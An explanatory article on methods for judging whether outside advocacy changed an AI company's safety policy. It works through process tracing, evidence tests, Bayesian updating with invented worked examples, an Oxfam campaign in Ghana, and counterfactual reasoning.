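# Did outside pressure change an AI company's safety policy? Process tracing and counterfactual tests

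## What it means to say that outside pressure changed a company's safety policy

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules about how they test, release and oversee their systems, and they often revise those rules. When a revision follows a campaign, a critical news report or a leak by an employee, observers tend to credit outside pressure. Checking whether they are right means identifying the cause of a single event. Political scientists and evaluators of advocacy have methods for doing this, but these methods only work when the claim being tested is clear, and "the campaign caused the change" is ambiguous.

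In an invented case, an NGO accuses a developer on 3 March of releasing a model without publishing the results of its safety tests. The NGO organises an open letter, and two newspapers cover it. On 24 March the developer announces that it will publish test results on the day of every future release. The NGO tells its donors that the campaign forced the change. A company spokeswoman says that staff had been drafting the policy since the autumn.

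Both statements may be true, since a company can leave a draft untouched for months until a reporter calls. The claim that outside pressure changed the policy has at least five meanings. Each compares what happened with a different counterfactual about what the company would have done, and when, without the pressure but with everything else the same.

| What the campaign did | What the company would have done without it |
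|---|---|
| Produced a change at all | Carried on releasing models without test results |
| Brought the change forward | Adopted the same policy in September |
| Made the change stronger | Promised in March to publish results "where practicable", with no deadline |
| Made the change public | Given staff the same rule as an internal instruction that no outsider could check |
| Made the change last | Adopted the same policy in March and dropped it at the next hurried release |

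The spokeswoman's answer is mainly evidence against the claim that the company would have changed nothing without pressure. A company that already had a draft would probably have adopted something eventually. But the draft may have had no launch date or contained a weaker rule, and the company may never have meant to publish it. The NGO's "forced" is the strongest possible claim, but a gap of three weeks fits acceleration just as well, in which pressure only brought forward a change that was coming anyway.

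Checking whether a change lasted takes the longest. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, call this "policy durability," a term they borrow from the political scientist Eric Patashnik. They give two American examples. Airline deregulation survived strong early opposition, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986 looked momentous when it passed but was undone over the following years. An analyst who looked only at the announcement of each change would count them as equal successes.

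### Policies, advocates and rival explanations

A safety policy is a developer's stated rule or commitment about how it builds, tests, releases or oversees its systems. The term also covers protection for staff who raise concerns.

Outside advocacy is deliberate pressure on a company by NGOs, journalists, or whistleblowers who take a concern outside it. *The elusive craft of evaluating advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) uses a similarly broad definition, which covers research, activist journalism and coalition-building as well as lobbying, and includes efforts to change corporate decisions. Whistleblowers are an awkward fit because they usually work for the company. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), at least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. "Outside" therefore refers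 to where the concern goes. A researcher who complains to her manager is part of the company's internal debate, and she becomes an outside advocate when she calls a reporter. She may have few official places to go, because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

Campaigns rarely act alone, so evaluators often ask whether a campaign contributed to an outcome that other causes also helped to produce. *Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) gives a usable test, which is whether the intervention was a necessary part of a package of causes that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the invented case, the package might consist of the autumn draft, an executive willing to sign it, and the campaign. If the draft and the executive were both in place in January and the policy did not change,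 that is some reason to think the campaign was the missing element. The same campaign against a company with no draft might have led to a press release but no change in policy.

A rival explanation is another account of why the policy changed, which the analyst tests against the same evidence. Most rivals take one of a few forms. Internal momentum is work or intention inside the company that was already leading towards the change before the pressure began, such as the autumn draft. Concurrent pressure is another force acting on the company in the same period, such as a law, a lawsuit, a customer or a competitor. For example, a hospital group might have refused in February to renew its contract without seeing test results. A common cause is a single event that produces both the advocacy and the policy change. Suppose the model had given a teenager dangerous instructions in January, and the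 incident prompted both the NGO's report and an internal review. The campaign and the new policy would then arrive close together even if nobody at the company had read the report.

Outside pressure can contribute to a change that a company was already moving toward, though people who argue about credit tend to forget this. A common cause of both the pressure and the change is more damaging to the NGO's claim, because it explains the timing that made the claim attractive. It is also easy to overlook, so evaluators try to identify rival explanations early. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, the Center for Evaluation Innovation's guide for assessing advocacy, places this in the second of seven steps, before gathering the evidence.

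### Promise, document and practice

"The company changed its policy" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an executive promised something, that the company published a rule, or that staff now do something different. The promise, the published rule and what staff do can differ greatly.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had itself published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public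 documentation. A company may guard its weights well without publishing how, so the scores measure public documentation and leave actual practice largely unknown. Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything, because the company might already have been doing everything it promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend public progress reports partly to clarify whether companies acted differently than they would have without the commitments.

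An announcement made under pressure may not be a change in policy. *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005 and counted the press releases about good works that each target issued in the following six months. Boycotted firms issued more of them, and firms with a good reputation to protect were the most likely to do so. McDonnell and King distinguish these "prosocial claims" from concessions because the claims dilute the criticism without addressing its subject. If the invented developer had responded to the NGO by funding a university safety centre, the campaign would have had an effect, but the rule on test results would not have changed.

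Measures that a company adopts for show sometimes gain substance later. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes research by McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule on 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. The social responsibility committees and annual reports that companies set up under pressure usually became permanent, and they brought in staff, sometimes former activists, who cared about the subject. Nike spent years denying responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories, then adopted a code of conduct and began audits in 1999, and created a board-level responsibility committee and a public report in 2001. An analyst therefore has to date the promise, the document and the practice separately, and campaigners may have contributed to one but not another.

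### How pressure reaches a decision

Outsiders can have changed a policy only if something they did reached the people who decided on it. This can happen by several routes, each of which should leave a different trace.

Reputation is the most familiar channel for outside pressure. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had moved their employers to spend more on responsible AI, by which they meant fairness, ethics and bias. All 16 named the fear of bad press. The companies came from sectors such as finance, entertainment and electronics, so the findings should be applied to a frontier developer with caution. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reports a similar finding from Brayden King's research, that the boycotts with the most media coverage are the most likely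 to change a company's behaviour. Evidence of this kind of pressure would be a response that comes soon after the coverage and answers its specific complaint, with the press office involved in the drafting. However, one of the 16 interviewees said that their company hid its responsible AI work because a public effort would invite criticism. Fear of bad press may therefore strengthen a practice while making it less visible.

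Outsiders can pressure AI developers through staff morale and recruitment in a way they can't with most firms. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) argues that AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because they are in short supply. Its leading example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department project. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The traces of this kind of pressure are open letters, resignations, declined job offers, and messages from management to staff about the issue. None of Wang, Datta and Dickerson's interviewees brought up collective action, which suggests that this route matters much less where engineers are easier to replace.

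Customers and investors apply pressure through money. Customers can cancel, switch, or write a demand into a contract. Investors can file shareholder resolutions, which almost always failed to win a majority in the Kellogg research but did put issues on the corporate agenda. Investors may also reprice the risk. Ion Bogdan Vasi and King, in work that the Scholars Strategy Network summarises, found that outside analysts rated firms facing many environmental challenges as riskier, and that the firms' financial performance then suffered. Evidence of this route should appear in sales figures, contract terms, votes at shareholder meetings and analysts' notes. If an NGO claims that its boycott hurt a developer but usage rose throughout, the NGO would need to show that the boycott did harm by another route.

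Regulators and courts leave the best-dated records, such as letters of inquiry, complaints, subpoenas and draft bills. A policy that changed because of them will often share wording or deadlines with the legal text. The threat of legal action can also change a policy before anyone files anything. One interviewee told Wang, Datta and Dickerson that companies fear even weak lawsuits because discovery, in which each side must hand over documents, could expose embarrassing material. If an attorney general opened an inquiry because of a newspaper investigation, the inquiry is part of the causal chain that began with the newspaper. If the inquiry was under way before the reporters started work, it is a concurrent pressure and counts as a rival explanation.

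Finally, outsiders may change a policy without any threat, by telling executives something they did not know. The typical trace is a quick, narrow correction that matches the disclosed fact, with an internal investigation that begins after the disclosure and no earlier sign that senior people knew. Information from outside can also help people in the company who already want the change. Several of the interviewees kept lists of other companies' public failures to show their own management, so a slide citing such a failure would also be a trace.

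In practice, the routes overlap. In early March 2026, OpenAI began amending its days-old agreement with the Pentagon to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. By then, many of its employees had signed an open letter supporting its rival Anthropic, which had refused to contract with the Pentagon without such limits, and Fortune (2026) described some of chief executive Sam Altman's weekend posts as an apparent effort to calm his own staff. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude had climbed to the top of Apple's App Store charts, which suggested that customers were switching in protest, and that outside critics had accused OpenAI of undercutting Anthropic. All of this happened within about a week, so the order of events cannot be used to separate the influence of staff from that of customers or critics.

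### Who needs to know

Campaigners need to know what changed a policy so they can choose their tactics. A group that wrongly credits its open letter will write another one, when a quiet briefing to a regulator may have caused the change. Funders need to know so they can choose which groups to support, but the people who report to them have a stake in the result. Teles and Schmitt observe that many groups will claim to be the decisive force behind any legislative success, though no such success is the work of one organisation. Some funders and charities now check such claims. Coffman, in *Week 9*, describes how Oxfam Great Britain picked about eight of its campaigns at random each year and had an external evaluator compare each campaign's account of a policy change with other "causal stories".

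Companies also have reasons to want to know whether outside pressure changes policy. King has suggested that a boycotted firm might do better to wait, now that so many campaigns compete for attention. Whether this is good advice depends on whether pressure fades or builds up inside the firm. A developer that wants its safety commitments to look sincere also has a reason to deny that outside pressure influenced them. Historians will later find these denials alongside campaigners' claims of victory, and both are poor sources if nobody tested them while drafts and memories were fresh.

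Teles and Schmitt are sceptical that such testing can succeed. They call advocacy evaluation a craft of trained judgement and think it almost impossible to evaluate a particular project, because chains of cause in politics are long and unclear. However, their main cases are national laws that took decades and involved hundreds of organisations. A few people usually make a company's decision over weeks or months, so the chain is shorter, though much of the evidence is in private documents.

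### One company deciding once

Statistics is good at answering what an intervention tends to do, which is a different question from whether it was responsible in an individual case. Dawid and Musio (2021) draw this distinction in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* and argue that only the second question requires counterfactuals.

Group data can put bounds on the probability that a boycott caused a given concession. In the Kellogg research, companies gave in to about 22% of 210 boycotts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of similar companies would have made the same change without a boycott. Of 100 companies, 22 would then change if boycotted and 10 would change if not. At most 10 of the 22 would have changed anyway, so boycotts caused at least 12 of the 22 changes, or 55%. The share could be higher, because boycotts may also have deterred some companies that would otherwise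 have acted, just as fear of criticism kept one interviewee's employer silent. If boycotts deterred all 10, they caused all 22 changes. Under the assumed 10%, the probability that a boycott caused a given concession is therefore between 55% and 100%. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) discusses bounds of this type, which are needed because nobody can observe the same individual both with and without the treatment.

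Even this estimate requires a fair comparison between the two groups and a figure for the companies left alone, which was invented for the calculation. A fair comparison is difficult because advocates choose their targets, often because a company looks vulnerable, and researchers cannot assign campaigns to AI developers at random. Frontier developers are also too few, and their decisions too different from one another, to form a useful sample. Even without these obstacles, a rate of 55% would not show whether the announcement of 24 March was one of the 12 or one of the 10. The evidence for that has to come from inside the case: the date on the draft, the messages that followed the reporter's call, and the wording that changed between versions. Process tracing weighs such evidence using four tests, which differ in how much a pass or a failure proves.

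## How process tracing tests a causal claim

Process tracing is based on the idea that a cause usually leaves evidence of the steps by which it produces an effect. If a newspaper story led a developer to publish its test results, somebody at the company read the story and took it to somebody with authority, who made a decision. Each step probably left an email, a calendar entry or a memory. The political scientist Andrew Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, compares the method to detective work and suggests asking, for every explanation, who should have told what to whom, when, and with what effect if the explanation is true.

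### The procedure

The analyst starts by defining the outcome specifically enough to test. In the invented case of the NGO and the test results, "the developer became more open" is too vague, so the analyst would use a statement with a date and a wording, such as "On 24 March the developer announced that it would publish test results on the day of every future release." Under Oxfam's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for evaluating the charity's own campaigns, the evaluator chooses up to three target outcomes and establishes how far each one happened before looking into causes. The evaluator also documents what the campaign did, because a campaign that was barely carried out is unlikely to have caused the outcome.

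The analyst next lists rival explanations. Bennett recommends drawing them from four sources: the campaign's own account of how it works, accounts from other participants and reporters, existing social science theories, and a standard checklist of things that mislead evaluators. Two items on the checklist come up very often with companies. One is an outside event in the same period, such as an election, and the other is selection, which here would mean that campaigners picked a company that was already wavering. Bennett counts leaving out a plausible rival among the most common mistakes in case studies, because the omission distorts how the analyst interprets the evidence on every other explanation.

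Before looking for evidence, the analyst then writes down the traces that each explanation should have left. The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015), a guide based on a textbook by Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen, advises breaking an explanation into as few steps as possible, each leading directly to the next, and naming who does what at each one. For the invented campaign, the steps might be that a reporter calls the press office, which alerts the head of policy, who takes the autumn draft to the chief executive, who approves it. Each link needs its own evidence. A phone log shows that the reporter called, but it takes something like a message mentioning the call to show that the press office alerted the head of policy because of it.

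Writing the list in advance protects against hindsight, since someone who already has the documents can make almost any of them fit the explanation they favour. According to the guide, this is not always practical, because analysts cannot always know what to look for. Bennett also defends explanations that turn up partway through the research. He thinks a single unexpected find can be strong enough to make a new explanation the most likely one without further corroboration, and that fresh evidence from the same case can strengthen it. He compares this to a doctor who suspects a rare illness after an odd test result and runs another test on the same patient. If an analyst finds a comment from a customer's lawyer in the margin of the draft, the customer becomes a possible cause of the change, and the analyst can look for more evidence in the customer's contract.

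The guide sorts evidence into four kinds. Accounts are what people say in interviews or minutes. Trace evidence proves something by existing, as the minutes of a meeting prove that it took place. Sequence evidence is the order of events, and pattern evidence is statistical, such as a count of how often a company changes its policies. Oxfam asks for confirmation from independent sources wherever possible, but tells evaluators not to question a campaign's targets if doing so might damage the campaign. The evaluator then records the omission and how much it weakens the findings. In a campaign against an AI developer, those targets would be the executives who know most about the decision.

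The analyst then reports the result, including which expected traces were missing and which rival explanations were not ruled out. Oxfam accepts that an evaluation may be inconclusive. Its protocol also summarizes each finding as a "contribution score", which combines how fully the outcome happened with how much the campaign contributed. The second-highest score covers both a crucial contribution to a partial outcome and an important contribution to a full one, so readers need the written analysis to tell how much the campaign contributed.

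### The four tests

Pieces of evidence differ in how much they can prove. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted them into four tests, based on two properties. The first, which the Centre for Development Impact calls certainty, is how sure the analyst would be of finding the evidence if the explanation were true. The second, uniqueness, is how hard the evidence would be to account for if the explanation were false. Suppose the explanation being tested is that the NGO's campaign caused the announcement of 24 March.

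A straw-in-the-wind test looks for a trace with little of either property. For example, the analyst might learn that the head of policy read the newspaper coverage on the morning it came out. This fits the explanation that the campaign changed the policy slightly better than it fits rival explanations, but heads of policy read newspapers anyway, and one who missed the article could have heard about it from a colleague.

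A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. The campaign can only have caused the decision if the company knew about the accusation before it decided. If minutes show that the chief executive approved the policy and its launch date in February, and nobody at the company had heard from the NGO by then, the explanation fails. Passing the test proves little, because almost any company would have heard of a public accusation within three weeks. The test depends on when the company first heard of the accusation, which may have been before the NGO went public on 3 March. Campaigners and reporters often send a company their findings before publishing them, so an approval dated 1 March would not rule out the campaign as a cause.

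In a smoking-gun test, the analyst looks for evidence that hardly anything but the claimed cause could explain. This could be an email of 20 March in which the chief executive writes that the open letter leaves the company no choice. Oxfam calls such evidence a "signature" and gives the example of an official policy that reproduces text from the campaign's materials. If the analyst finds no such email, the campaign may still have caused the change, because executives often make these decisions by phone.

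A doubly decisive test has both properties, so either result settles the question. Suppose the developer keeps a confidential file on every policy change that frankly states the reasons for it, and gives the analyst all of it. The file should cite the campaign if the campaign caused the change and some other reason if it did not, but few outsiders will ever see such a file.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, explains what makes one test stronger than another. A hoop test is harder to pass when the trace it requires is rare. One of his examples is the claim that women had high status in the Indian state of Kerala, which implies high female literacy and life expectancy. Since most of India did badly on both measures at the time, Kerala's good figures strongly supported the claim. An equivalent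 test for the invented company would require it to have changed the exact rule the NGO had attacked and no other, which few companies would do by accident.

Conversely, failing to find a smoking gun weakens a causal claim more when traces of that type are common. If the developer normally thanks outside critics by name in its change log but names nobody in this entry, the claim that the campaign changed the policy is weaker than it would be if the developer never thanked anyone.

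Mahoney also explains how to build a causal claim out of shorter links. The analyst looks for an intermediate step without which the outcome could not have happened, then asks whether that step could have happened without the suspected cause. The announcement needed the chief executive's signature. If she signed only because a second newspaper was about to run the story, the coverage was necessary for the signature and therefore for the announcement. Short links like this are easier to judge than the whole chain, but the conclusion holds only for the outcome as the analyst defined it. Without the coverage, she might still have signed the same document in September. In that case, the coverage was necessary for an announcement in March but not for the policy.

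All these tests depend on generalisations about how people and companies behave, and Mahoney warns that a mistaken one can ruin the inference. If a generalisation describes only a tendency, a hoop or smoking-gun test that relies on it becomes a weaker straw-in-the-wind test. Passing several weak tests can still add up to stronger evidence, because a false explanation is unlikely to pass many of them by luck.

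### Putting numbers on the evidence

How much several straws add up to is a question about probability, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. Bennett, Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, and Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs have all worked on this form of the method. The analyst gives each explanation a prior, which is its probability before the new evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. The updated probability of an explanation H after evidence E is

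P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E),

where P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the explanations on the list. With two explanations, everything turns on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, however striking the evidence looks.

Evaluators sometimes describe evidence in terms borrowed from medical testing. Stedman-Bryce's *Avoiding the data trap blog 2* recommends looking for evidence with high sensitivity (the evaluator is likely to find it if the claim is true) and a low Type I error (other explanations are unlikely to produce it). Each of the four tests corresponds to a different combination of sensitivity and Type I error. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from a 50% chance that the campaign caused the change.

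| Test | Chance of finding the trace if the campaign caused the change | Chance if it did not | Probability of the claim if the trace turns up | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |

The second row illustrates Mahoney's argument about difficulty. If only 5% of companies would have the trace by chance, passing the hoop test would raise the claim's probability to 95% instead of 66%.

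Real cases usually have more than two possible explanations. Suppose another developer changes a safety policy six days after a critical news report. The analyst considers three possibilities: that the company would never have made the change without the pressure, that it had already planned the change for that date, and that it had planned the change for later and the pressure brought it forward. The analyst assigns these possibilities priors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

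If the pressure was needed, a response within six days is fairly likely, since companies that give way often do so while the story is fresh. The analyst puts this likelihood at 0.6, and at 0.5 if the pressure brought the change forward. If the company had already planned the change for that date, the likelihood is only 0.05, because the report would have to have come out just before it by coincidence. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18 if the pressure was needed, 0.15 if it brought the change forward, and 0.02 if the date was already planned. Dividing each product by their total, 0.35, gives the updated probabilities.

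Then someone finds a draft of the policy dated before the report. The probability of finding such a draft is 0.05 if the company had no intention of acting, and 0.8 under either of the other explanations.

| | Pressure was needed | Already planned for that date | Planned, but brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of the six-day gap | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the timing | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
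| Likelihood of the earlier draft | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability after the draft | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

With the draft, the explanation that gives the journalists the most credit falls from 0.51 to 0.06, but pressure also made a difference if it brought the change forward. The probability that pressure affected the date (the sum of the first and third columns) only falls from 0.94 to 0.89. The probability that the company would have made the change sooner or later (the sum of the second and third columns) rises from 0.49 to 0.94. A draft is therefore mainly evidence about whether the change was coming anyway, and timing mainly helps establish whether pressure affected the date.

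The draft is equally likely under the last two explanations, so it does not help distinguish them. A launch date in the draft would help. Suppose the draft names the day the company acted, and the analyst gives this a likelihood of 0.01 if pressure was needed, 0.5 if the company had already planned that date, and 0.02 if pressure brought the change forward. The probability that the company kept to its schedule then rises from 0.11 to 0.76. Anyone who obtains a draft should therefore check it for a date before drawing conclusions from it.

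A probability of 0.83 for "brought forward" also leaves open whether the pressure brought the change forward by three days or three years. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), says that the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. Estimating how much sooner the company acted takes a separate argument about what it would have done without the pressure.

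### Where the numbers come from

Critics can object that the analyst made the numbers up, because nobody has measured how often a company with no intention of changing its policy has a draft of the new one on file. The best reply is to vary the numbers and see which conclusions still hold.

| Change to the inputs | Pressure was needed | Already planned for that date | Planned, but brought forward |
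|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Likelihood of a draft if pressure was needed: 0.30 instead of 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Likelihood of the six-day gap if planned for that date: 0.30 instead of 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Priors of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

"Brought forward" remains the most probable explanation in every row, but its lead over the next explanation shrinks from 0.72 to 0.10. The 0.30 in the second row is easy to defend, since companies draft many policies that they never adopt. The 0.30 in the third row is also easy to defend if the company always announces policies at an annual conference and the newspaper timed its story for the same week. The last two rows match because each makes "already planned" six times stronger relative to the other two explanations, one by changing the likelihood and the other by changing the prior. A sceptic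 who distrusts the campaign from the outset will therefore reach the same probabilities as one who thinks the timing was a coincidence.

Some evaluators prefer to avoid the arithmetic. Aston and Wadeson (2024), in *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, compare three versions of process tracing in international development and argue for a "middle path" that combines the evidence tests with rubrics, which are scales with a description of each grade. *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023), one such set, treats the uniqueness of the connection between a project and an outcome as essentially a smoking-gun test. Verbal grades avoid false precision, but grading a draft as "highly unique" to a planned change still requires a guess about how often other companies have such a draft, and the wording makes that guess harder to see and dispute. Bennett thinks the formal version shows promise but has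 not yet been proved to improve on traditional practice, and he notes that even trained researchers make mistakes with Bayesian logic. A sensible compromise is to use the numbers to find which judgement the verdict depends on, then put the remaining effort into that judgement.

Multiplying the separate likelihoods is only correct if the pieces of evidence are independent given the explanation. Suppose three newspapers report that an earlier draft exists, and all three got it from the same spokeswoman. An analyst who counts the draft three times will cut the probability that pressure was needed to about 0.0003, when it should stay at 0.06. Different kinds of evidence can also be dependent. A company that had written nothing would struggle to produce a policy in six days, so if pressure was needed and the company still acted that fast, it probably had an abandoned draft. The fast response therefore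 makes the draft less surprising, and the analyst should set the probability of finding a draft, if pressure was needed, closer to 0.30 than to 0.05. For each new item, the analyst should ask how probable it is given the explanation and all the evidence already considered.

Missing evidence should be weighed in the same way. Suppose that the analyst has full access to the company's files, searches them after establishing the six-day gap, and finds no draft. If the company had been planning the change, the search would have found a draft 80% of the time, so the probability that pressure was needed rises from 0.51 to 0.83. If the analyst instead works from outside and would see an existing draft only one time in twenty, finding nothing raises the probability only from 0.51 to 0.52. A leaked draft would still be as strong evidence as before, provided that poor access had lowered the chance of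 seeing one in the same proportion under every explanation. Most people who study AI developers work from outside, so they can learn a good deal from finding a document but very little from failing to find one. The exception is a document that the company would have good reason to publish. If a developer insists that it had planned a change for months but never publishes any evidence of the plan, that is mild evidence against its account.

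Another objection, from the political scientist Sherry Zaks, is that rival explanations in social science can often be true together. The three explanations in the example cannot be, because the analyst worded them to exclude one another. But "the NGO caused it" and "a customer caused it" can both be true. If the analyst makes their probabilities add up to one, an angry email from the customer will lower the probability that the NGO had any influence, even if the NGO's report was what angered the customer. The analyst can avoid this error by listing the combinations: the NGO alone, the customer alone, each sufficient without the other (overdetermination), or the two together when neither would have been enough. The email then eliminates the first and leaves three. However, these finer distinctions require the analyst to supply more likelihoods, and there may be too little evidence to support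 them.

Even a well-worded list of explanations can be incomplete. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations the analyst lists, so an omitted one gets none. Suppose that, in the three-explanation example, a dangerous incident some weeks earlier had prompted both the news report and an internal review. If the analyst had given this common cause a prior of 0.2, scaled the other priors down, and set its likelihoods at 0.5 for the timing and 0.6 for the draft, its posterior would have been 0.34. The posterior for "brought forward" would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.55, which is almost as big as the largest fall in the table above. The first of Bennett's ten best practices is to cast a wide net for alternative explanations.

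### Oxfam's health campaign in Ghana

Oxfam used its protocol on a campaign for free health care in Ghana. In a 2021 report for the Swedish aid research body EBA, the methodologist Barbara Befani calls this the first application of process tracing to development evaluation that she knows of. A coalition of Ghanaian organisations ran the campaign with Oxfam's support and wanted the government to fund free care from taxes. It argued that the National Health Insurance Scheme was unfair and reached far fewer people than the authorities claimed.

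The dispute over numbers became the part of this case most useful for process tracing. According to Oxfam (2011), the coalition launched its report, *Achieving a Shared Goal* by Apoya and Marriott, on 9 March 2011. The report put the scheme's coverage as low as 18% of the population. The National Health Insurance Authority and the World Bank had claimed about two thirds, according to Moszynski's BMJ article *Oxfam warns countries not to copy Ghana’s “flawed” health insurance scheme* (2011). The authority issued a rebuttal on 17 March, and Oxfam answered it eight days later.

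Stedman-Bryce evaluated the campaign in January 2013 (*Effectiveness Review*, 2013). The Centre for Development Impact later used the case to illustrate its guide, setting out five steps by which the campaign was expected to influence policy: civil society groups coordinate their advocacy, the public learns about the weaknesses of the insurance scheme, the public demands free care, officials support free care to win public approval, and officials amend policy.

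One of the two claims the guide tests in this case is that the campaign made its member organisations better at planning and working together. As straw-in-the-wind evidence, the guide cites a briefing where members could question the people who wrote a report on the insurance scheme, and a marked increase in advocacy after the campaign published its own report. The claim also passed its hoop test, which required that there had been little coordinated advocacy beforehand. This rules out the possibility that the groups were already working together on the issue. It does not rule out another rival explanation the guide lists, that other movements were promoting coordinated advocacy at the same time, and the guide calls for separate evidence on that.

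The other claim is that the insurance authority changed its method of counting active members because of pressure from the campaign. This claim is closer to the subject of company policy, because it concerns a decision inside an organisation that had publicly rejected its critics. The guide offers a smoking gun as evidence. At an international meeting in Geneva, Ghana's delegation said that the campaign's report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures." The guide considers it very unlikely that the delegation would have said this if the report had had no influence, especially after the authority's initial dismissal, and concludes that the statement gives high confidence in the claim. It adds that evidence this direct is unusual and that evaluators should not wait for it.

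The details somewhat weaken the statement as smoking-gun evidence. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, identified the speaker as Sylvester Anemena, the chief director of the health ministry. He told the meeting that the scheme covered 34% of the population, not the 67% officials had previously thought. Anemena led the delegation and was conceding a point to critics, which makes his statement credible. But he did not work for the insurance authority, and he spoke of revised figures, whereas the claim is about a new counting method.

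The authority explained the method in a statement that MyJoyOnline also published. It said that until 2009 it had mostly added each year's new members to all previous ones, which would soon have put membership above Ghana's population. Its management decided in 2010 to count only active members, and its annual report for that year used the new method. If this is accurate, the decision came before the campaign's report of March 2011, and the claim that the campaign caused the new method fails a hoop test. However, the statement does not mention the campaign, and it is the authority's own account, given after the fact, of a decision that reflects well on it. The annual report for 2010 could also have gone to press after the campaign's report appeared.

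An example with illustrative numbers, not the evaluators' own, shows how much depends on the authority's account. Suppose the odds that the campaign caused the new method start at even, and that Anemena's statement is 20 times as probable if it did. The probability rises to 95%. If the authority's account is then five times as probable under the rival explanation, the odds fall from 20:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Someone who thinks Anemena was only talking about figures would use a ratio much lower than 20 and could easily end up below 50%.

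Both accounts could also be true. The authority may have started changing its method in 2010, and the campaign's report may have pushed the ministry to check the old figure and publicly admit that it was wrong. The campaign would then have contributed to the correction without causing the new method, and by a different route from the one in the guide's chain. Anemena called the report "helpful", which suggests that officials learned from it, and he did not mention public demand. In any case, correcting a membership figure falls far short of making health care free.

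Befani and Stedman-Bryce reworked the evaluation in Bayesian form in 2017. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes their approach, Contribution Tracing, as a way to reduce confirmation bias by giving evaluators explicit criteria for collecting data and measuring their confidence. Such criteria help here because an evaluator would have to say whether the claim is about the figure or the method. But the remaining doubt about the method is about dates, and minutes from 2010 recording the authority's decision would do more to resolve it than refining the probabilities.

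## Estimating what would have happened without the pressure

Process tracing can show that a chief executive knew about a news story and had it in mind when she signed a new policy. It is harder to establish what she would have done without the story, because events that did not happen leave no documents. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that analysts who cannot run experiments have only two ways to test whether one event caused another. They can look for similar cases in which the supposed cause was absent, as researchers could after the facial recognition audits of 2018–2020. Or they can imagine the same case without the cause and argue about what would have followed.

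Many historians distrust counterfactuals. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", and critics complain that people invent whichever alternative history suits them. In a dispute over credit, the NGO will imagine that the company would never have changed without pressure, while the company will imagine that it was about to change anyway. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up the first systematic rules for constraining such arguments, and *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) revised and extended them.

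### Changing one thing and following the consequences

The analyst should change as little of history as possible. Tetlock and Belkin call this the minimal-rewrite rule. Levy gives the example of the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq if Al Gore had won the 2000 election, which would have required changing only a few ballots in Florida. For an AI developer, a comparably small change would be an editor deciding to hold a story. A developer that had never cared about its reputation would be a far larger change, since it would have hired different people and attracted different investors, and nobody could say what it would have done in March.

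Even a small imagined change can have side effects, so it must be compatible with everything the analyst holds fixed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this requirement "cotenability." Levy gives the example of Robert Fogel, who estimated how the American economy would have grown without railroads and argued that other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. Jon Elster objected that the technology behind the car would also have made railroads possible. An analyst would make a similar mistake by removing an NGO's campaign while keeping a law that the campaign had helped to pass.

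Fearon rejects the common objection that imagining an event's absence is pointless if the event had to happen. In his view, the analyst should check whether removing the event would also have changed something else that affected the outcome. If a reporter was always going to find a company's missing test results, the analyst can still ask what the company would have done had she not found them.

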